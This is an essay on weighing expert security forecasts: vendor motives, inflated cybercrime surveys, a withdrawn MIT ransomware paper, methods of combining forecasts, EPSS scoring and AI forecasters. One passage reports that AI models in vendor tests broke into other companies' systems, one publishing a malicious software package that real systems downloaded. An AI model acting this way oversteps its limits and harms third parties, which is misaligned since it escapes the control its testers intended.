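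As with Y2K, people who heed a warning may credit their precautions when nothing bad happens. If half of all false alarms are mistaken for successful prevention, the average blame for a false alarm halves, and the first expert starts to warn at a probability of about 2.4%.

None of these thresholds depends on how likely a threat must be before the listener should act. If an expert warns only at 5% and thinks the risk is 3%, a bank that should act on a 1% risk gets no warning. If the expert's estimate is between 5% and 30%, a small website that should act only above 30% gets a warning it would do better to ignore. Both could use the expert's actual probability. The ratio of 20 is invented, and the research described here doesn't measure how much blame security experts expect. The ratio is probably higher for a hospital's head of security than for someone who writes a newsletter.

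### How cybercrime figures get inflated

Estimates of what cybercrime costs are often far too high, and much of the inflation happens without researchers lying. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows how. If researchers ask 1,000 people about their losses and scale up to a population of 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the total. Errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but an exaggeration has no upper limit. The problem is worse for rare crimes. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% make up losses, as many as half of the reported cases could be false.

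The US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft reached nearly 5,000 people. The researchers threw out two answers as unreliable and estimated losses of $15.6 billion. With those two answers, the estimate would have been about $53 billion. The estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so excluding two answers would be enough to explain the 2006 dip, and identity theft may not have fallen at all.

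Florêncio and Herley suggest comparing the average loss with the median. In a 2007 phishing survey by the consultancy Gartner, the median was $200 and the average was $857, so a few large claims supplied most of the total. They would discard any survey that doesn't publish its method and some measure of how concentrated the losses are, and they conclude that nobody should put any faith in the surveys that existed. The security researcher Adam Shostack, whose own book they quote in support, mostly agreed but argued for a small exception in Shostack + Friends' *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). The $500 billion estimate recommended earlier also starts from surveys. Those surveys are larger, which helps, but relying on them is one more reason to take the estimate's wide interval seriously.

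A vendor can quote the largest of many bad estimates without inventing anything. Within about two years, speakers' estimates of the value of cybercrime ranged from $560 million to $1 trillion. The $1 trillion came from the head of security at AT&T, in testimony to the US Senate. In 2012 slides for the University of Cambridge, Richard Clayton, one of the researchers who later checked such figures, traced that number to the antivirus company McAfee and attributed it to "very dubious multiplication". But the $560 million came from an employee of Cisco, which also sells security products. The two companies had much the same motive, yet their figures differ by a factor of almost 1,800, so the motive can't explain much of the difference.

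Detica's case looks more like salesmanship. In February 2011 it published a study with the British government that estimated cybercrime cost the UK £27 billion a year, according to the Cabinet Office's *Report released into the cost of cyber crime* (2011). About £21 billion of this fell on businesses, mostly through stolen secrets and espionage, which are very hard to value. Two months later Detica began selling a service to protect companies against that kind of theft. Harrison called the study a "first effort" and said some people in government thought the figure too low. Information Age noted that Detica would hardly have built the service if it hadn't expected real demand, so its motive could be read both ways.

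The Ministry of Defence's chief scientist asked a group of academics for better estimates of what cybercrime costs. Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012) estimated in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* that tax and welfare fraud cost a typical citizen a few hundred pounds a year, while crimes that exist only because of the internet cost tens of pence. Defending against those internet crimes cost far more than the crimes themselves. The botnet behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion blocking spam. They also found that inflated counts of phishing sites and attackers had led some police forces to think the problem was too big to tackle, although a few gangs were behind many of the incidents. They recommended spending less on antivirus software and more on catching criminals.

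This group had an agenda as well. In *Debunking cybercrime myths* (2012), a post on its blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the group said its study set out to debunk scaremongering that governments and defence contractors were using to justify surveillance. The follow-up study, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), reported that about half of all property crime was now online. The group had little reason to exaggerate that result, because it had set out to debunk scaremongering.

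### The ransomware paper that MIT withdrew

In April 2025, two researchers at MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, and two employees of the company Safe Security published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues). The paper covered 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them (80.83%) to groups that used AI.

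They reached that figure by labelling a group as an AI user and then counting every attack it had made, whether or not AI played any part. Their table lists eight criminal groups, whose attacks add up to exactly 2,272. Some of the labels also had weak support. For the Akira group, which contributed 314 attacks, the source was a web page whose title described it as "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period they were counting. Without Akira, the share falls to 70%. They also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, the worms of 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

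In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the figure rested on "comprehensive, real-world data". According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many of these groups, then called the paper "almost complete nonsense", and his fellow researcher Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, said its method made him laugh. MIT Sloan took the paper down and promised a revised version. Siegel said its main points were that criminals' use of AI was growing and that someone should find a way to measure it. Those points are reasonable but much weaker than the subtitle.

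Safe Security stood to gain from the 80% figure, but that doesn't show that the incentive caused the error. The MIT researchers also signed the paper, and people with no product to sell could make the same counting mistake.

### Why it is hard to show that a protection is unnecessary

A vendor who says "you need this to be secure" has a further advantage, because no evidence can prove the claim wrong. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a break-in shows a system to be insecure, but nothing ever shows that a system is secure, since an attack may still come. To refute "you must do X to be secure", you would have to find someone who is secure without doing X. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but even that doesn't show the password was secure.

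A single successful attack refutes the opposite claim, that X is *enough* to keep you safe. New attacks can therefore add to the list of precautions, but no observation can remove one. Herley gives the example of the rule that people should have a different strong password for every account. Following it for 100 accounts would take as much memorizing as the first 1,362 digits of pi. He found that none of the common password rules came with evidence of better outcomes. He concludes only that nobody would find out if the rules were useless.

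In a comment on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a reader objected that security is a matter of degree, so the question should be how secure something is and against whom. Herley had anticipated this. Comparing people who do X with people who don't may not refute the claim that "X makes you safer." If the two groups fare the same, X's defenders can reply that passengers on ships with and without lifeboats also fare the same until a ship sinks, or that the attack is too rare to detect without studying millions of users.

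*Guarantees in Security* (2024) is more optimistic and argues that security claims can improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. This works well for claims that a defence is enough, because a successful attack is a counterexample, but it doesn't help with claims that a defence is necessary.

Herley's remedy is to say in advance when a security measure should make a visible difference. A vendor might claim that a product cuts the share of firms broken into each year from 4% to 2%. If 5,000 firms use the product and 5,000 similar firms don't, about 100 of the first group and 200 of the second should be broken into that year. If the number is about 100 in both groups, the claim is wrong. The condition has to be precise. A warning about "a sufficiently motivated attacker" can't be tested, because any attacker who didn't get in can be said to have lacked motivation.

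### Quantum forecasters and AI developers

Michele Mosca, co-author of the quantum survey discussed earlier, is a founder and the chief executive of evolutionQ. The company wrote the survey's questionnaire, and the Global Risk Institute included a conflict-of-interest declaration about evolutionQ's products in the 2023 edition. Many of the experts who answered the questionnaire work on building quantum computers, a field that gets more funding when people expect progress.

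Given the declaration, readers can check for bias in what the authors chose to emphasize. The 2023 summary pointed out that 46% of the experts saw more than a 5% chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years, which means that 54% put the chance at 5% or less. But the authors also warned that a hurried migration could create new weaknesses and that investors might lose interest in quantum computing, and neither warning helps to sell anything.

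Readers can also consider how large the bias would have to be to change a decision. The lower of the latest survey's ten-year averages is 28%. Experts' interests would need to have inflated that figure almost threefold to justify ignoring it for someone who would act on a 10% risk, and 28-fold for someone who would act on a 1% risk.

When AI developers warn about their own product, they also advertise it. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman made this complaint after Anthropic announced Mythos. Altman heads OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who has a reputation as a sceptic to keep up, called the announcement overblown for other reasons. His *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic* points out that the testers had switched off sandboxing, which isolates a program from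 the rest of the computer, and that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* disclosed that its reporter was engaged to an Anthropic employee and so had asked outside experts. One of them, Alex Stamos, called the company's effort to repair software before releasing such models "a big deal, and really necessary". Stamos, who works for a security company, predicted that models anyone can download would catch up at finding bugs in about six months, which was about right. Everyone in this argument had some reason to take their side, and their motives didn't help identify the good forecast.

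A company can promote its product by disclosing that product's failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests (Huo 2026, *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*). Anthropic's testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. In *海外模型巨头相继“暴雷”，AI安全不该被异化为能力秀场*, a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) argues that such disclosures have become a way to promote a model as a generation ahead.

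That is probably fair for one part of the disclosure. Anthropic's claim that its model can break into real companies helps to sell the model, but its admission that it set up the test wrongly does not. Nor does its admission in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its first search, of about 141,000 test records, had missed a fourth case. A reader can accept the admissions of error more or less as they stand and look for outside confirmation of the claim about the model's ability.

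### What a motive tells you

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some threat is serious. A vendor would warn about it 95% of the time if it were serious and 80% of the time if it weren't, so the vendor's warning should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 23%. An independent expert would warn 80% of the time if the threat were serious and 10% of the time if it weren't, so the expert's warning should raise the estimate from 20% to 67%.

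The vendor's warning is therefore nearly worthless as evidence, but a motive to warn doesn't make the threat fake, so it is no reason to lower the estimate below 20%. If the vendor says there is nothing to worry about, the estimate should drop to about 6%. In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley similarly says that junk figures don't make cybercrime unimportant.

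We know very little about how much incentives change forecasts. The studies of cybercrime costs compare published totals, so they can't show what the same people would have said with nothing at stake. A better test would ask experts with and without a stake the same precise question and score their answers. The results would still be hard to interpret, because people also choose jobs partly based on what they believe. Someone convinced that quantum computers are coming is more likely to start a company that protects against them.

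In the meantime, these four checks are more useful than guessing at motives:

1. **Has the expert disclosed an interest?** Disclosure only helps if someone then looks harder. The cover of the ransomware paper named Safe Security, and journalists repeated the 80% anyway.
2. **Could someone else repeat the method?** Anyone could check the ransomware figure by adding up eight numbers. The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 fail this test for the public, since the companies are withholding their methods.
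3. **Has the expert said anything that goes against their interest?** Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), from a company that sells AI-based defences, stresses that nearly half of the security staff it surveyed don't feel ready for AI-powered attacks. Its own figures show that this share was 60% in 2024 and is now 46%. Admitting a mistake counts too. In June 2009 Schneier agreed that websites should stop hiding passwords as people type them, and a week later he wrote "So was I wrong? Maybe. Okay, probably", as Herley (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, recalls.
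4. **Do people with opposite interests agree?** Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, but both gain if AI looks powerful, so their joint statement is weaker evidence than it seems. Google's decision to fix the Chrome flaws that XBOW exploited is stronger evidence, because a software maker has good reason to dispute a flaw in its own product.

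## Score forecasters and combine their estimates

If an expert has a track record, it is better evidence than the expert's motives. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent specialists disagreed about how the Cold War was going, so he began collecting predictions that could later be checked. The specialists did barely better than chance, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock later found a small group who did much better, whom he called superforecasters.

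Few people who argue about botnets, quantum computers or AI-enabled attacks have a record like this, because the events they forecast are rare or years away. The closest substitutes are two sets of technology forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

### How recent forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists 172 questions about threats to humanity. The 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 covered weapons, climate technology and AI, but not cyberattacks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, and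 their typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
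| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected less change than specialists in both fields, which made them more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI. This may partly explain why the two groups' overall scores were level. GovAI's participants also underestimated AI progress when they expected AI to reach the elite-exploit threshold around 2030. Anyone using a superforecaster's estimate of a cyber threat should therefore check how much it depends on AI staying roughly as good as it is now.

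Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Much of security is like that too, so it helps to check whether predicting "the same as last year" would have been more accurate than a given forecaster. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts, enough to move a middling forecaster to roughly the 84th percentile. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

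Short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run views to trust. The most accurate participants were as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as the least accurate, and the tournament did not bring the two sides together. This seriously limits any attempt to settle the quantum dispute by checking who has been right about smaller questions.

The second set of forecasts did include a question about hacking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had some experience working in AI, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

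| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench, tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

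Respondents' benchmark forecasts were furthest off on hacking. Some didn't extend the existing trend. Others guessed that companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, and this guess made their forecasts worse.

Some respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On three of the benchmarks, 86% or 87% of the ranges contained it, so those ranges were slightly too wide. The figure was 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The 130 Cybench ranges are not 130 separate tests of calibration, though, because one surprising result can make many of them miss. Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than people who expected it later. The tournament had produced much the same result.

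### Ways to combine five forecasts

When no record shows which expert to trust, combining their forecasts is usually safer than choosing one. For example, five experts might put the chance of a crippling attack on a company within five years at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%.

The mean is 15.6%. The 50% forecast alone supplies 10 of those points.

The median, or middle forecast, is 5%. It doesn't depend on how far away the extreme forecasts are. In the quantum survey described earlier, 13 of the 26 experts put the chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years at 30% or less and the other 13 put it higher, so the median was about 30%.

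To average log-odds, each forecast is converted to odds, the logarithms of the odds are averaged, and the result is converted back to a probability. The five forecasts correspond to odds of 1 to 99, 1 to 49, 1 to 19, 1 to 4 and 1 to 1, which average to about 1 to 13, or 7.2%. On the log-odds scale, the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 50% to 9%, so one very confident sceptic can lower the average a lot.

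Extremizing pushes a combined forecast away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1. With a factor of 1.5, a forecast of 7.2% (odds of about 1 to 13) becomes 2.1% (about 1 to 47).

Cooke's method, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, weights experts by their performance. The experts first answer questions from their field to which the organiser already knows the answers. For each question, they give a best estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the truth. Experts get more weight when their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about 90% of the time. Poorly calibrated experts get no weight. If only the experts who said 5% and 20% got any weight, in the ratio 60 to 40, the combined forecast would be 11%. If only those who said 1% and 2% did, in the same ratio, it would be 1.4%.

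In the Delphi method, experts forecast anonymously, and a facilitator shows everyone the group's answers and reasons. The experts then revise their forecasts, often over several rounds, before anyone combines them. Suppose the expert who said 50% had counted any break-in as a crippling attack. After seeing the others' reasons, that expert might change to 10%, and the mean would fall to 7.6%.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is similar to Delphi but shorter. Each person estimates privately, the group discusses the differences, each person privately estimates again, and the organiser averages the second estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up misreadings and share evidence, and nobody has to agree. The ransomware workshop in the nine-model study of AI misuse followed a similar order.

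A prediction market lets people trade a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. If it trades at 7 cents, the market's forecast is roughly 7%. People who are confident or well informed can bet more, which gives their views more weight in the price. But markets are poor at estimating small chances of distant events. Suppose a contract on an attack within ten years costs 3 cents and a trader is sure the real chance is 1%. Betting against it ties up 97 cents for ten years to earn an average of 2 cents, which is worse than a savings account, so the price may stay at 3 cents.

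### Why the choice matters most for rare disasters

If the threshold for buying protection is 5%, the mean and the average of log-odds are both above it, the median is exactly on it, and the extremized forecast is well below it. The decision therefore depends on the formula used to combine the five forecasters' estimates.

This happens much less with forecasts near 50%. If the five had said 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80%, the mean would be 52%, the median 50%, the average of log-odds 53% and the extremized forecast 54%. Few decisions would depend on which of these was used.

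The formulas also differ in which experts affect them most. If the most worried expert went from 50% to 90%, the mean would rise from 15.6% to 23.6%, and the average of log-odds from 7.2% to 10.7%. If the most sceptical went from 1% to 0.01%, the mean would barely move, but the average of log-odds would fall to 3%. The median would stay at 5% in both cases. A single forecast of exactly 0% would make the average of log-odds zero, whatever the others said, so an organisation that uses it should set a floor on the forecasts, such as 0.1%, before it sees the answers.

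The right formula depends on why the experts disagree. If exactly one of the five understands the threat and nobody can tell which, the mean is the correct answer, since each expert has a one-in-five chance of being the one who does. Part of the quantum dispute is like this, because either error correction keeps working on very large machines or it doesn't.

Averaging wastes some of the evidence when each expert holds a different piece of it. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) illustrates this with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed one. One coin is drawn at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it come up heads. Heads is twice as likely from the two-headed coin, so each forecaster puts the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. If they both saw the same flip, the combined answer is still 2/3. If they saw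 different flips, each flip doubles the odds, which brings them to 4 to 1, and the combined answer is 4/5.

How far to extremize a combined forecast, or move it closer to 0% or 100%, depends on how much information the forecasters share. You can't tell this from the forecasts alone. Cryptographers who have all read the same papers by Gidney and Google share much of their information, so their combined forecast needs little extremizing.

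The coin example starts from a 50% chance, as does the more detailed model that Satopää and colleagues build, but a rare disaster has a much lower base rate. Suppose the base rate is 5%, and two experts with entirely separate evidence each raise it to 10%. Each has roughly doubled the odds, so their combined evidence justifies a forecast of 19%. Extremizing their shared 10% by a factor of 1.5 in the usual way gives 3.6%, which is lower than either forecast and lower than the base rate.

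Pushing the forecast away from the base rate instead of away from 50% fixes this. With a base rate of 1%, the same factor of 1.5 raises the first five experts' 7.2% to about 18%, while the standard formula lowers it to 2.1%. For a rare threat, the standard formula can therefore give an answer that is too low by a factor of eight.

### How much each method has helped

The most famous evidence comes from a contest that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran from 2011 to 2015, in which five university teams forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on about 500 questions. It won clearly by selecting good forecasters, training them, putting them in teams and combining their answers with a formula.

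The company that grew out of the project says its superforecasters' median was 35% to 72% more accurate than any rival team. However, the contest weighted Brier scores by how much people participated, and *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that such a rule can reward exaggeration, whereas the ordinary Brier score does not. Even if this flaw had given the project an unfair lead of 10% to 20%, it would still have won.

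The common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had secret information is based on a comparison between analysts and a combined forecast from thousands of ordinary volunteers, with a few dozen superforecasters among them. This comparison is at least as much evidence for combining forecasts as for superforecasters.

Other researchers tested the methods separately:

- On extremizing, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 political events. A different comparison first corrected each person's forecast for typical errors of judgement and then averaged the log-odds.
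- For Cooke's method, Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, took 33 expert studies, calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions and checked them on the rest.
- Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted the studies in which Delphi did better or worse than simply averaging people's separate answers.
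- For IDEA, Hemming and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef.
- On markets, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, assigned more than 2,400 people at random to trade or to state probabilities, and scored them on 261 events.
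- Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, measured the effect of less than an hour of training in how to reason about probability.

| Method | Compared with | Result | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | Individual forecasters | About one standard deviation more accurate | AI, climate technology, weapons |
| Extremized log-odds | Several common formulas | More accurate | World politics |
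| Correcting each forecast, then averaging log-odds | Simple mean | Brier score 26.7% better | Outside security |
| Cooke's weights | Equal weights | Better in 26 of 33 studies | Volcanoes, food poisoning, invasive species and others |
| Delphi | Average of separate answers | Better in 12 studies, worse in 2, level in 2 | Mixed |
| IDEA | Individual forecasters | Group averages almost always better | A coral reef |
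| Prediction market | Simple mean | More accurate | World politics |
| Training | No training | Brier score 6% to 11% better | World politics |

None of these tests was mainly about cyberattacks, and only the tournament's 38 questions were largely about technology. Nobody has shown that the gains carry over to security, but I expect the simplest ones to, because averaging out people's errors isn't specific to politics.

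Two results in the table need qualifying. Markets beat the simple mean, but they lost to teams of forecasters when the organisers gave more weight to recent answers and to people with good records, then recalibrated the combined forecast. Cooke's weights produced ranges about twice as informative as equal weights did, but those ranges were somewhat less well calibrated on the questions held back for checking. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by cancelling random errors, while markets and more complex formulas also reduce shared bias and use more of what people know. So if every expert has the same reason to exaggerate, averaging their answers won't remove the exaggeration.

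An organisation could try Cooke's method in security by asking experts questions that will be settled soon, such as how many attacks above 1 Tbps Cloudflare will report next quarter. Experts who did well would deserve more weight in forecasts about next year's botnets, but the tournament gives little reason to give them more weight in forecasts about quantum computers in 2040.

For most organisations, a sensible default is the median of the estimates experts give privately in a second round, after discussion. It needs no past scores, no single expert can move it far, and the discussion catches people who misread the question. The mean is worth calculating too. If the mean and median fall on opposite sides of the action threshold, the decision depends on the worried minority's reasons, which deserve a closer look.

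### A security forecast with a real record

The exploitation of known software flaws is one part of security that produces enough events to score forecasts properly. Companies have far more of these flaws than they can repair, and attackers use only a small fraction of them. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit each publicly listed flaw in the next 30 days, and GitHub shows these scores to programmers (GitHub, 2024).

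The older and better-known score, CVSS, rates how severe a flaw is from 0 to 10. The SANS Internet Storm Center points out that a flaw rated 9.8 in obscure software that nobody attacks is less dangerous than one rated 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using. Empirical Security, which builds the EPSS model and sells support for it, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that a company that repairs everything rated 7 or higher has to deal with more than half of all published flaws.

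Suppose a company has 1,000 unrepaired flaws. EPSS gives ten of them a 90% chance of being exploited within a month and the other 990 a 0.5% chance each. The company should expect attackers to exploit about nine of the first group and five of the second. Repairing the ten removes nearly two thirds of the expected exploitation for 1% of the work. A ranking would have put the same ten first, but the company needs calibrated probabilities to estimate the risk left in the other 990 and decide when to stop repairing. Its own risk is lower than these figures, because EPSS estimates the chance of exploitation anywhere, not just on its network.

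EPSS works because its developers can check many forecasts quickly, which nobody can do with forecasts about a CRQC. It covers more than 318,000 flaws, and each forecast is for the next 30 days. If 10,000 flaws have a score of 1%, attackers should exploit about 100 of them in a month. If they exploit 500, the developers can see the error by the next month and correct it.

Quick answers also let forecasters test whether a new method is better. In May 2026 Empirical Security compared the fourth and fifth versions on the same data by how well each ranked exploited flaws above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The fourth version scored 0.514 and the fifth 0.633. Empirical Security says it also refined the calibration, but gives no figure.

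The method can't score a flaw that nobody has published, so it is no help against zero-days. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, objected in an older critique that outsiders could not see how the model worked and that it relied on data that companies might stop donating. AI could also change attackers' habits faster than the model learns them, although a monthly check would at least reveal that.

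### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, scores forecasters from 0 to 100. A forecaster scores 50 by answering 50% every time, and 100 by giving 100% to everything that happens and 0% to everything that doesn't. Harford reported in October 2026 that superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and the public 62.8. General-purpose language models scored just over 61.

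AI caught up with superforecasters sooner than most people expected. In a February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2033. By July, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The survey forecasts could still prove right, because they were about AI beating superforecasters, not matching them. But a simple trend line in the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* came much closer, pointing to parity in November 2026.

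Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a more direct contest in which professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions. The bots are language models that search the news before giving a probability. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

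A large crowd of forecasters helps only if its members are reasonably good. In the same contest, the median of all 274 bots in summer trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best bots did. In spring, Metaculus found that teams of two to ten strong bots did a little better than the best bot alone, and that adding dozens of weaker ones made the result worse.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raises a fair objection to the claim of parity on that benchmark. The human score comes from 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' work, but the Forecasting Research Institute makes the same point about its own results and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. The Metaculus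 contest avoids this problem and also had no clear winner.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), writing on a forecasting forum, found that by August, 442 of the 527 forecasters had done worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it. Someone who finds an active market on the right question can use its price instead.

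AI forecasts are weaker on two kinds of question that matter in security. Security decisions usually depend on conditional forecasts, such as how likely a break-in is *if* a company delays a repair. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that specialists still rated them below top superforecasters. Both human and AI forecasters also keep underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it had solved one by November.

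The main advantage of AI forecasters is their low price. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one AI system how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The answer, 7%, took five minutes and cost $8. A second system said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. A small company that can't afford a panel of human forecasters could still ask several AI systems about its own risks every month.

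Agreement between AI systems, however, is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters, because many of the systems use the same few language models and draw on the same news. If three systems all estimate 7%, the combined forecast should stay close to 7%, and a company should count the three as little more than one forecaster when combining their estimates with those of its human experts.

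## Get opposing experts to agree on a test

Averaging two camps' forecasts can produce a number that neither camp believes, and it does not show why they disagree. If the experts are willing, they can look for the reason themselves. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted a method called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together and publish the result whichever side it favours. Academics who disagree usually attack and defend each other's papers in journals instead. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) quotes a researcher who had tried both and called the journal exchange "much more confrontational, much less constructive".

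The practice is older than Kahneman's campaign for it. In 1988 the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, whose experiments on whether people should help to set their own goals had given opposite results, designed new experiments together to find out why. Later projects have mostly followed the same steps:

1. Each side describes the other's view until the other side accepts the description.
2. The two sides look for an observation on which their views predict different results.
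3. Before anyone collects data, each side writes down what every possible result would mean and how far it would change their minds.
4. They publish together, usually after a neutral arbiter has helped to settle arguments about method, and the paper states whatever they still disagree about.

The first step alone would have settled most of the argument about Reaper's size, because Check Point and Netscout would have noticed that they were counting different things. The third step matters because people easily explain away an awkward result once they have seen it.

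Isch and colleagues heard from 29 researchers who had worked on 13 of these projects. About 34% said that people had changed their minds, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Conflicts were rare and usually minor, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine had reservations. But nobody said that the results had favoured the other side. Fair tests ought to go against some people, so either those people didn't reply, the results were too mixed to favour a side, or people don't recognise when results go against them. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a project replied, so the survey probably makes the method look easier than it is.

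Mixed results seem common. *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) tested three rival theories about political views and stubbornness on 6,181 Americans, and its subtitle is "The Answer Depends on the Question". An arbiter of several such projects told Isch and colleagues that both sides had perhaps been exaggerating beforehand.

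### Four months of argument, then eight weeks more

The psychologists could run an experiment and see the result within months. Forecasters who disagree about a disaster decades away have to rely on argument. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants had four months to discuss their forecasts and earned rewards for persuasive arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much.

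Some readers thought the superforecasters hadn't spent enough time on the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried participants, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years.

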